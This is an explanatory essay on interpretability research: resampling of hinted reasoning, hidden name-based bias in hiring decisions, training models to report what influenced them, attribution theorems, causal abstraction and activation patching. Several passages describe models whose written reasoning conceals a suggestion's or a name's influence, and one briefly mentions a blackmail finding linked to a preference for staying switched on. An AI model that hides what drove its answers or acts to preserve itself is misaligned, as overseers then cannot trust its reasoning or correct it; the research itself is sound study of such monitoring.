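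They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the question followed by the first sentence of the reasoning produced with the hint, and had it finish the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end. Any remaining preference for the hinted answer must come from the reasoning, since the prompt no longer contains the hint. The procedure therefore measures the part of the hint's total effect that passes through the written text.

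The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was added, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The researchers describe the hinted reasoning as "nudged", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. They contrast this with the view that the model first settles on the hinted answer and then makes up reasons for it.

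How gradually the share rose is more informative than the fact that it rose, because the researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and a model that has just read an argument for B will tend to answer B. A good comparison would be reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without any hint. If the share rose in the same way, the gradual rise would be a property of arguments for wrong answers in general and not of hints.

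The slope also doesn't rule out the other view, that the network had settled on B from the start. Such a network could still write a case for B one point at a time, and that case would persuade an unhinted model just as gradually. Macar and colleagues point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which fits better with a bias than with a fixed decision. That is reasonable evidence about hints in general, but in these 40 questions the hint did change the answer.

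A similar pattern appeared in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. In its reasoning, it might call a candidate overqualified, but models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions. Across eight résumés, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men. The statistical test was not significant for three of the eight. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression and not from changing the sentences, so some of them may have accompanied the decision without contributing to it. If the figure is roughly right, most of the name's effect passes through reasoning that looks neutral, and a reader who searched the text for signs of bias would probably find none.

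### What models say they relied on

When a model gives the answer a user suggested, the user may want to know whether it reached that answer independently or just went along. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked the models themselves. Each prompt contained a question, usually with a remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". It also instructed the model to end its reply with a line beginning "RELIED ON", listing any information its answer depended on, or "none".

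To check these lines, the researchers removed the suggestion and had the model answer the question four more times. Let c be the number of those answers that match the suggested one.

| Answer with the suggestion | Matches without it (c) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the suggestion | 0 or 1 | Influential |
| Matches the suggestion | 2 | Not scored |
| Matches the suggestion | 3 or 4 | Non-influential |
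| Doesn't match the suggestion | Any number | Non-influential |

The model reasons again each time it answers, so the test captures the total effect of the suggestion, including whatever passes through the reasoning.

A test based on only four answers is imprecise. If a model would give the suggested answer 40% of the time without the suggestion, and has just given it with the suggestion present, the test has about a 48% chance of labeling the suggestion influential, a 35% chance of leaving it unscored and an 18% chance of labeling it non-influential. Labeling errors make even a perfectly accurate model look somewhat worse than it is. However, they can't explain scores close to chance, and when people reviewed 100 of a trained model's mistakes, they questioned only 8 of the labels.

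Zhou and colleagues score models by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of how often a model reports a suggestion that influenced it and how often it leaves out one that didn't. A model that always reports the suggestion scores 0.50, as does a model that never reports it. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows some of these scores, along with those of Qwen3-8B before and after the training described below.

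| Model | Influential suggestions reported | Non-influential suggestions reported | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

For most of the models, the written reasoning rarely mentioned a suggestion that had influenced the answer, while GPT-5 mini's reasoning mentioned the suggestion almost as often when it made no difference as when it did. How reliably the reasoning reveals an influence also depends on where the information appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentioned only 8% of influential suggestions from users, but 92% of influential answers from a key in the system prompt. It never mentioned the key when the key had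 made no difference.

### Training models to report influence

The training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to correct the model's own replies. The researchers kept the model's reasoning and answer but rewrote the last line to name the information if the test had found it influential and to read "none" otherwise. They then trained the model on the corrected replies. On a smaller test set of 105 questions, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90.

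Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule that reports the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, without using a model, scores 0.76 to 0.89. The rule does well because a model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the user by coincidence. The harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule scores exactly 0.50. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on this test, so it learned to tell, in some cases, whether it would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

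What the model learned was partly specific to the kinds of information in its training, which were users' suggestions, retrieved passages, results from tools and answers from other AI systems. Accuracy also rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for a user's claim of expertise, which was new to the model, but hardly changed for notes in the system prompt. A version trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting its dependence on tools, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

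Training can make a model's reasoning more accurate about what influenced its answer without improving its final line. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning instead. Its reasoning then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. CREDIT had a milder version of this problem. When the model drafted a "RELIED ON" line in its reasoning, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of replies, compared with 2% before training. The same model produced both lines about the same answer, so neither can be a simple readout of how it reached that answer.

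Zhou and colleagues write that influence "measures dependence, not internal reliance". If a model answers "Berlin" with or without the user's suggestion of Berlin, the removal test labels the suggestion non-influential. The model may still have copied the answer from the user, as it might from the passage about Berlin in the previous section. "RELIED ON: none" can therefore be correct about the removal test but wrong about what the network did. A user who wants to know whether the model's agreement counts as independent evidence needs the removal test's result, since it shows that the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

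### Training models to predict the effect of edits

CREDIT teaches models about a few kinds of information in short factual questions. Karvonen and colleagues used much more varied examples from the prompt-editing experiments in their CHIVE pipeline. They showed a model one of its own replies and a proposed edit to the prompt, such as renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

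Both models became clearly better at predicting the results of new experiments, including ones on prompts from a different source. The improvement partly extended to hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to practically every question about whether removing a hint would change its reply. In one test, users gave their own opinion on a moral dispute before asking for the model's. After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion would change its verdict and in 9% of the cases where it wouldn't. On multiple-choice questions with hints, the rates were 83% and 53%, so its answers were much less useful for telling the two kinds of case apart. The large model said yes too rarely, and even after training did so in only 11% of the moral cases where the opinion had mattered.

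A model might make these predictions using information about its own internal state that no outside observer has, which researchers call *privileged access*. It might also have learned from the examples how it tends to behave, as an outside observer could. To distinguish these explanations, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen only the replies and had no special training, also did about as well as the trained models on new experiments.

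This is evidence that the predictions come from general knowledge of what the model tends to do. It isn't conclusive, because an earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction when the questions were about hints. The training may need more data before such an advantage appears on varied prompts. But a model could produce these results without inspecting its own computation, and neither a correct prediction about an edit nor the result of the edit itself explains the mechanism involved.

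Training the models to give full explanations of their behavior worked less well. The explanations were often specific and confident but wrong. They helped weaker models predict the outcome of experiments but misled stronger ones.

### How an important sentence came about and how the model used it

The 13th sentence of the model's reasoning on the base-16 problem made the right answer much more likely. Resampling establishes this well, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that sentence. The model may have detected that something was wrong with the answer of 20, or it may tend to try a second method after a quick first answer on any problem. Either explanation is consistent with the sentence and with its effect on the final answer.

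It is also uncertain how later steps use a sentence. In the bottle example, an experimenter could change the written "36" to "46". If the model then answers 42, its answer depends on the written number, but the network could have subtracted 4 by a general procedure or recalled a familiar sum. If the model still answers 32, it may have ignored the written number and worked from the prompt, or it may have used the number and corrected it without comment.

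Macar and colleagues give the best reason to think that written reasoning reveals more than this. A network can do only so much computation in a single pass, so on a complex problem it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. This is plausible for the number 419,430, which the model works out over many sentences and then uses. It is less convincing for motives, because a preference for staying switched on could influence a decision without any long calculation, so a model would not need to write it down. The argument therefore supports the findings about maths more than the finding about blackmail.

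Even for maths, a sentence's effect need not come from the meaning of its words. The activations the model stores for a sentence can hold information that the words don't express, which is how line breaks and punctuation could carry part of a suggestion's influence in the experiment by Im and colleagues. Replacing a sentence changes both its words and its stored activations, so resampling can't show which mattered. To separate the two, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the words the same, for example by activation patching.

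## What input and output can determine in principle

Exclusive-or takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two short programs compute it in different ways. The *logic program* works out (a or b) and (a and b), then outputs 1 if (a or b) is 1 and (a and b) is 0. The *adding program* adds the bits and outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 2.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | Logic program's output | a + b | Adding program's output |
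|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An input intervention can only change a, b or both, which moves either program to another row of the table. The two programs give the same output in every row, so no number of input interventions can show which one is running.

Changing a value inside a program can show which method it uses. Suppose both bits are 1, and an experimenter forces (a and b) to 0 after the logic program has computed it. The program now has a 1 for (a or b) and a 0 for (a and b), so it outputs 1 instead of 0. The same change can't be made to the adding program, because it never computes (a and b) as a separate value. The two programs give the same output for every input but compute it differently, as networks trained on the same task sometimes do.

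### Tests, functions and algorithms

A *function* assigns an output to each input, and an *algorithm* is a series of steps that computes the output from the input. The complete truth table for exclusive-or determines the function but not which algorithm computes it.

In practice, experimenters rarely have the complete table. Someone who tested only the top three rows could not tell exclusive-or from plain "or", which differs only when both bits are 1. A fourth test would distinguish them. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token contexts, and a CHIVE investigation tries 5 to 15 edits. Any claim about untested prompts assumes that the model treats them like the tested ones.

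Each additional test rules out functions that would have given a different output. Tests can also rule out an algorithm by showing that the model doesn't compute the same function. But even testing every possible input can't distinguish between two algorithms that compute the same function.

### How far other evidence narrows the choice

The two programs are a contrived case, and an experimenter usually knows more about a system than its answers, such as its size. A network could add ten-digit numbers by storing the answer to every sum, but there are about 10²⁰ such sums, far too many for a network with a few billion weights. If such a network adds these numbers reliably, it must be using a method that needs less storage. The architecture also rules out some procedures, since a language model can't run one with more successive steps than it has layers unless it writes down intermediate results.

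Mistakes can also help show which algorithm a system uses, but only with an assumption about how each algorithm would fail. Suppose a system for exclusive-or is correct except when both inputs are 1, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. A logic program whose (a and b) is stuck at 0 would make this mistake, and so would an adding program whose sum can't go above 1.

Geiger and colleagues describe a related ambiguity. A network that makes one mistake may be following a simple algorithm imperfectly, or perfectly following a more complicated one that includes the mistake as an exception. The second description fits the behaviour better, but they think the first may explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the output as an error and tends to correct it.

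Finer measurements, such as probabilities or response times, can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. For example, an algorithm that works through a number digit by digit should take longer on longer numbers, while one that looks up a stored answer may not. However, two different algorithms can still match on every measurement.

Input and output can reveal something about the algorithm. With a short list of candidate algorithms and firm knowledge of the architecture, they may rule out all but one. But the list and the assumptions about the architecture come from outside the experiment, and the conclusion is no more secure than they are. For Gemma's mistake about randomNum, the edits ruled out a calculation based on the arithmetic alone and left at least three other processes.

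### Scores that leave out the behaviour

An experimenter who edits the input sees how the model responds. Many attribution methods instead report one score per input feature, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such a score can omit.

Take a model f that turns facts about a loan applicant into a credit score. The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. An attribution method gives each feature j, such as income, a score φⱼ by comparing the applicant's data x with a *baseline*, which is either one reference input or a whole distribution of them. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

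- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever f is a plain sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Two popular methods have both properties. SHAP computes Shapley values, with values from the baseline standing in for absent features. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to x and adds up the effect of each feature on the way:

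φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Suppose two credit models use only one feature, income. The baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Model A's score equals income. Model B's score rises to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls steadily and passes through 1 at an income of 1. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so by completeness the attribution for income must be 1 in both. But if the applicant's income rises to 1.1, model A's score rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.8. The attribution therefore can't show whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Linearity extends the example to models with many features.

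The theorem states this as a limit on tests. Suppose someone uses only φⱼ to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near x. The test's *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models with the behaviour, that it detects the behaviour. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models with a contrasting behaviour, that it correctly reports none. For any complete and linear method,

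sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the model achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the test can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The result requires a baseline that includes values of the feature outside the small range the user cares about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with various simple behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

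The guarantee also fails only in the worst case, so SHAP could still do well on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied how it does on average. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of x, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of the networks was a language model, so it is still unknown how often the scores are misleading for language models.

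They propose querying the model directly at many inputs near x. This works if the output can't change arbitrarily fast. In one example, the user wants to know whether changes of 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For one feature, the same formula gives a 92% detection rate with five evaluations.

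The theorem therefore doesn't cast doubt on a counterfactual that someone has tested. If a model's log-probability falls by 3 after an experimenter deletes sentence 12, that is a measurement of what the model does without sentence 12, and it is correct however other models behave. Leave-one-out scores report such measurements and aren't complete in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, because they needn't add up to the total effect. The theorem also concerns features with a range of possible values, while a sentence in a deletion experiment is either present or absent. Even then, a summary can lose information. For example, two documents can each have a Shapley value of 0.4 both when the model needs the two together and when either one is enough.

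*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two limits of counterfactuals as evidence about causes. One is redundancy, as with the duplicate documents. The other is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. Suppose a sentence switches an internal value between 1 and 2, and the output changes only if that value is 0. The internal value depends on the sentence and the output depends on the internal value, but editing the sentence never changes the output. Multiplying influences along a chain of sentences, as CAGE does, could therefore credit a sentence that has no effect on the output.

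### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about features that carry much the same information. Suppose two features have equal values in all the data. One model outputs twice the value of feature 1, and another outputs twice the value of feature 2. Their predictions are identical, but correct descriptions of the two models rank the features in opposite orders. Retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can produce either one.

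The theorem is about rankings of features by importance. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do. It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. "Complete" has a different meaning in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If retraining can produce two models whose scores put a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. A complete and stable ranking has the pair in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

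The proof is sound, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions. It is harder to determine how often retraining reverses the order of two features. Caraker and colleagues show that if two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data distribution unchanged, then for every model there is an equally accurate one with the two scores swapped. If the training procedure doesn't favour either feature, two retrained models will order them differently half the time. Features that are only correlated may behave differently. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly related, but one of them could still matter more in every retrained model.

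They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, which suggests the problem is common. They also checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This is good evidence that the results follow from the stated assumptions, but not that real models satisfy those assumptions. They are less careful in describing earlier work. They credit Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

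The conflict disappears for one fixed model, because anyone can rank the features by that model's scores. The theorem therefore doesn't affect questions about a fixed model, such as which sentence changed a chatbot's reply. It does affect claims about what models trained in a certain way generally rely on. For those claims, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. The average describes the training procedure, and a particular deployed model may differ from it.

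### Causal abstraction

Forcing (a and b) to 0 was easy because anyone can read the logic program. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand where such a value might be, or whether the network computes it at all. *Causal abstraction* sets the same standard as the first section for claiming that a network computes a value. Forcing an internal state must have the same effect as forcing the matching value in the algorithm.

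Researchers usually test this with *interchange interventions*, which force an internal value to what it would have been on a different input. The toy circuit from the first section compares two pairs of objects and outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. If the input is two squares followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, the squares match and the faces don't, so the circuit outputs 0. If we keep that input but force the result of the face comparison to its value on another input, where both faces smile, the circuit outputs 1.

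To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researcher uses activation patching to make the same change to the activations that supposedly hold the result for the faces. The network matches the algorithm on this trial if its output also changes to 1. The share of trials in which the two match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The test depends on how the researcher matches internal states to values. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned this task. Earlier work found no groups of individual neurons that corresponded to the two intermediate results, but it did find a match after rotating the space of activations, which means treating certain weighted sums of neurons as the variables. Allowing rotations seems modest, but it raises the question of how much freedom researchers should have in choosing the match.

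The adding program shows why the usual definitions require separate parts of the system, or separate variables after a rotation, for separate intermediate values. Without this requirement, its sum could be said to contain both (a and b) and (a or b), because the sum is 2 exactly when (a and b) is 1, and at least 1 exactly when (a or b) is 1. Forcing (a and b) from 1 to 0 would then mean changing the sum from 2 to 1, which changes the output to 1, as in the logic program. In the logic program, an experimenter can also force (a or b) to 0 while (a and b) stays at 1, but this is impossible in the adding program because the sum would have to be both less than 1 and equal to 2.

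Even that isn't enough if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
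3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and return new activations that produce the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

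In their experiments, this happened even with networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With a complicated map, the match was nearly perfect on test sentences even for untrained models with random weights. With only rotations and similar linear maps, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training.

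So a high interchange intervention accuracy is evidence that the model implements an algorithm only if the researcher has restricted the map. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that merely copies the first object before working out the answer. The accuracy stayed at about 50%, however complicated the map, and they suspect that their maps were still too small.

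Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of what it means to implement an algorithm, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child has learned to compare any two pairs, the algorithm that explains her success with shapes and faces should also work for arrows. They cite work in which researchers located intermediate values using only linear maps, and the locations helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task. Linear maps are a sensible default, partly because later layers can easily use information in that form, but a network may not store everything that way.

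### Explanations that hold only on some inputs

An explanation can pass every intervention with a very simple map and still name the wrong cause. *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, gives an example with two input bits, X₁ and X₂. The system copies X₁ to an internal value, X₃, and copies X₃ to the output, so X₂ has no effect on the output. But if X₁ and X₂ are equal in every input the researcher considers, an explanation that names X₂ as the cause can still pass every intervention.

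The researcher proposes that X₂ determines X₃, which determines the output. This explanation gives the right values for X₃ and the output on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). It also holds under interventions on the internal value X₃, since forcing X₃ to 1 makes the output 1. It fails only when the two input bits differ.

| X₁ | X₂ | Actual output | Output the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
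| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The post claims that the same problem affects the definitions in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025), which presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

One commenter replies that an explanation can be limited to typical inputs if it states the condition, here X₁ = X₂. The post's author agrees that the condition would make the predictions correct, but says the explanation would still misdescribe how the system works on those inputs. Another commenter argues that the problem is general, because for any finite set of inputs one can construct a system that fits the explanation on all of them but not on some other input. The author agrees that some assumption has to rule out such systems, but says that people who study networks' internals should work out which assumptions they need.

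I think the author is right about the explanation and the commenter is right about the remedy. Either bit is enough to predict outputs while the two are equal, but as a claim about which bit the system uses, the explanation is false, even if it states when it works.

In this example, changing X₂ alone exposes the mistake, because the output stays the same. The interventions on the internal value did not reveal this. For exclusive-or, by contrast, the experimenter had to intervene inside the program to learn what could not be learned from the inputs.

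The same thing could happen with a model that sorts emails by sender, if the header and signature names match in every test email. An explanation that wrongly credits the signature would pass every test until someone changed the signature and left the header alone. That edit is easy once someone notices that the names always match, but in a large set of ordinary prompts, many features may coincide unnoticed.

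## Experiments inside the network

Changing the signature in an email shows whether the sorting model's output depends on the signature, but not which parts of the network carry the sender's name from the text to the output. To find those parts, an experimenter has to change activations while the model runs. The usual method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

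### How activation patching works

Each layer of a language model has two main kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *MLPs*, blocks of simple units called neurons, process the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total for each position, the *residual stream*, which later layers use as input (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). An experimenter can patch one head, one neuron, or the whole running total at some position.

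*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates the procedure with verb agreement. The next word should be "is" after "The manager" and "are" after "The managers".

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the probability of "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
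4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3.

The result is the component's *indirect effect*:

IE = p("are" | "The manager", with the component's activation from "The managers") − p("are" | "The manager")

If patching one head raises the probability of "are" from 0.02 to 0.60, the head's indirect effect is 0.58. Researchers usually average this effect over many pairs of inputs, and often measure the difference between the model's scores for the two words instead of a probability.

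An experiment inside the network usually starts with a change to the input. Changing "manager" to "managers" creates the contrast, and patching shows where in the network that contrast is present and affects the output. A component with the same activation on both inputs has an indirect effect of zero, because the patch replaces its value with an identical one. For example, a head that detects that a verb should come next would score zero, even if the model could not produce either verb without it.

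Some experiments need no second input because they replace an activation with zero or with its average over many texts. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled choice unless it is the component's default value. As with deleted text, a value that the component never takes may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to what the experiment is testing.

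Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) combined input design with patching in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained small networks on lists of facts such as "kc = f", where each letter stands for an element of a mathematical group (a set with a rule for combining any two elements). The letters change meaning from one list to the next, so a network can't learn the answers in training and has to work them out from the list.

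A network often has more than one way to find the answer. Suppose the list ends with "dp =". If "dp = p" appeared earlier, the network can copy the answer. It can also get p from "dc = c", which shows that d leaves every element unchanged. Todd and colleagues therefore built lists where copying was impossible. Given enough facts, the network still answered almost perfectly, so it must have at least one other method.

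To find the part that does the copying, the researchers patched each of the network's 32 attention heads in turn, from lists that repeated the final fact into lists where copying was impossible. Over 200 lists, one head had an average indirect effect of 0.91, and no other head's was above 0.08. This head attends to the answer in the earlier copy of the fact and makes the model more likely to repeat it. When the researchers added a second copy with a wrong answer, the head made both answers more likely.

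### Two ways to add on a clock face

Like the two exclusive-or programs in the previous section, trained networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Hours on a clock face add modulo 12. For example, 8 + 6 and 10 + 4 both make 14, which is 2 modulo 12.

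Many of the trained networks represent the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. At frequency k, the number a is at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart.

An earlier study by Nanda and colleagues had found networks that add the two angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm. The network then gives each possible answer c a score for how close it lies to the resulting angle:

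Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

To add angles, a network has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Attention makes these products possible because an attention head multiplies information from the text by weights that also depend on the text.

The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The numbers 8 and 6 lie at 240° and 180°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of the answer, 2. This works for every pair that sums to 2 modulo 12 because their midpoints all lie on the same line through the centre. A network can double the angle approximately without multiplying the inputs, by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily.

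The drawback is that the score shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 12 and k = 1, the extra factor is |cos(π(a − b)/12)|.

| | 8 + 6 | 10 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, modulo 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock score for the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza score for the right answer | 0.87 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza algorithm then gives all twelve answers a score of 0, so no answer scores highest.

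### Why the networks combine several frequencies

No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, because 59 is odd, but many pairs come close. A network can compensate by adding up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. One Pizza network relied mainly on the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that are 10 apart, the extra factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but it is 0.93 at frequency 17, so the frequency-17 circle can supply the answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was above 90%.

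The Clock algorithm also benefits from using several frequencies, but for a different reason. At frequency 1, the right answer modulo 59 scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. If a network adds the scores at frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer gets 3 and its neighbour gets 0.69.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds Clock scores at m randomly chosen frequencies, with modulus n. The right answer beats every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

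m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of n = 59, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead greater than 0.4. The required number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds less than one frequency to this bound.

### What the outputs showed about the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input, and used the Pizza algorithm. Both reached perfect accuracy, so an experimenter could try all 3,481 possible pairs of inputs and still not be able to tell from the answers which network used which algorithm.

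The researchers distinguished the two networks partly by changing them. When they kept one circle and removed the rest, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts for points that are nearly opposite. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. With one circle left in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

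But the scores of the unaltered networks also contained evidence. In the Pizza network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a ratio they call *distance irrelevance*, which is the typical spread of right-answer scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

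An experimenter who could see the scores would therefore have had a good clue about the algorithm, which counts against the strict thesis that input experiments reveal nothing about internal steps. But the clue is useful only to someone who already has the two formulas to compare, and researchers derived both by studying the networks' internal representations.

The pattern also fits more than one computation. Zhong and colleagues prove that a method produces a factor of cos(w(a − b)/2) whenever it treats the two inputs alike and combines their coordinates only by weighted addition. They therefore define the Pizza algorithm by its output pattern rather than its exact circuit. Finding the pattern shows that a network uses a method from this family, but not how its neurons double the angle.

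Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out that missing step. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and adds to the scores of answers at twice that angle. Together the neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

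Here φ runs over a full circle, k is the same quantity as w in the formulas above, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Zhong and colleagues had run the neurons on every input and confirmed that they double the angle, which shows what this part of the network computes but not how.

Yip and colleagues also explain why output patterns can mislead. Networks thought to use the Pizza algorithm produced scores that were closer overall to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula, so picking the formula with the better fit would have identified the wrong algorithm. This happened because the networks had also learned weaker secondary circles, at twice the main frequencies, which fill in the scores where the Pizza algorithm fails.

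Networks may also use methods other than pure Clock or Pizza. Some appear to combine the two, using Clock for some circles and Pizza for others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

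### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a group, and only one number is in both groups.

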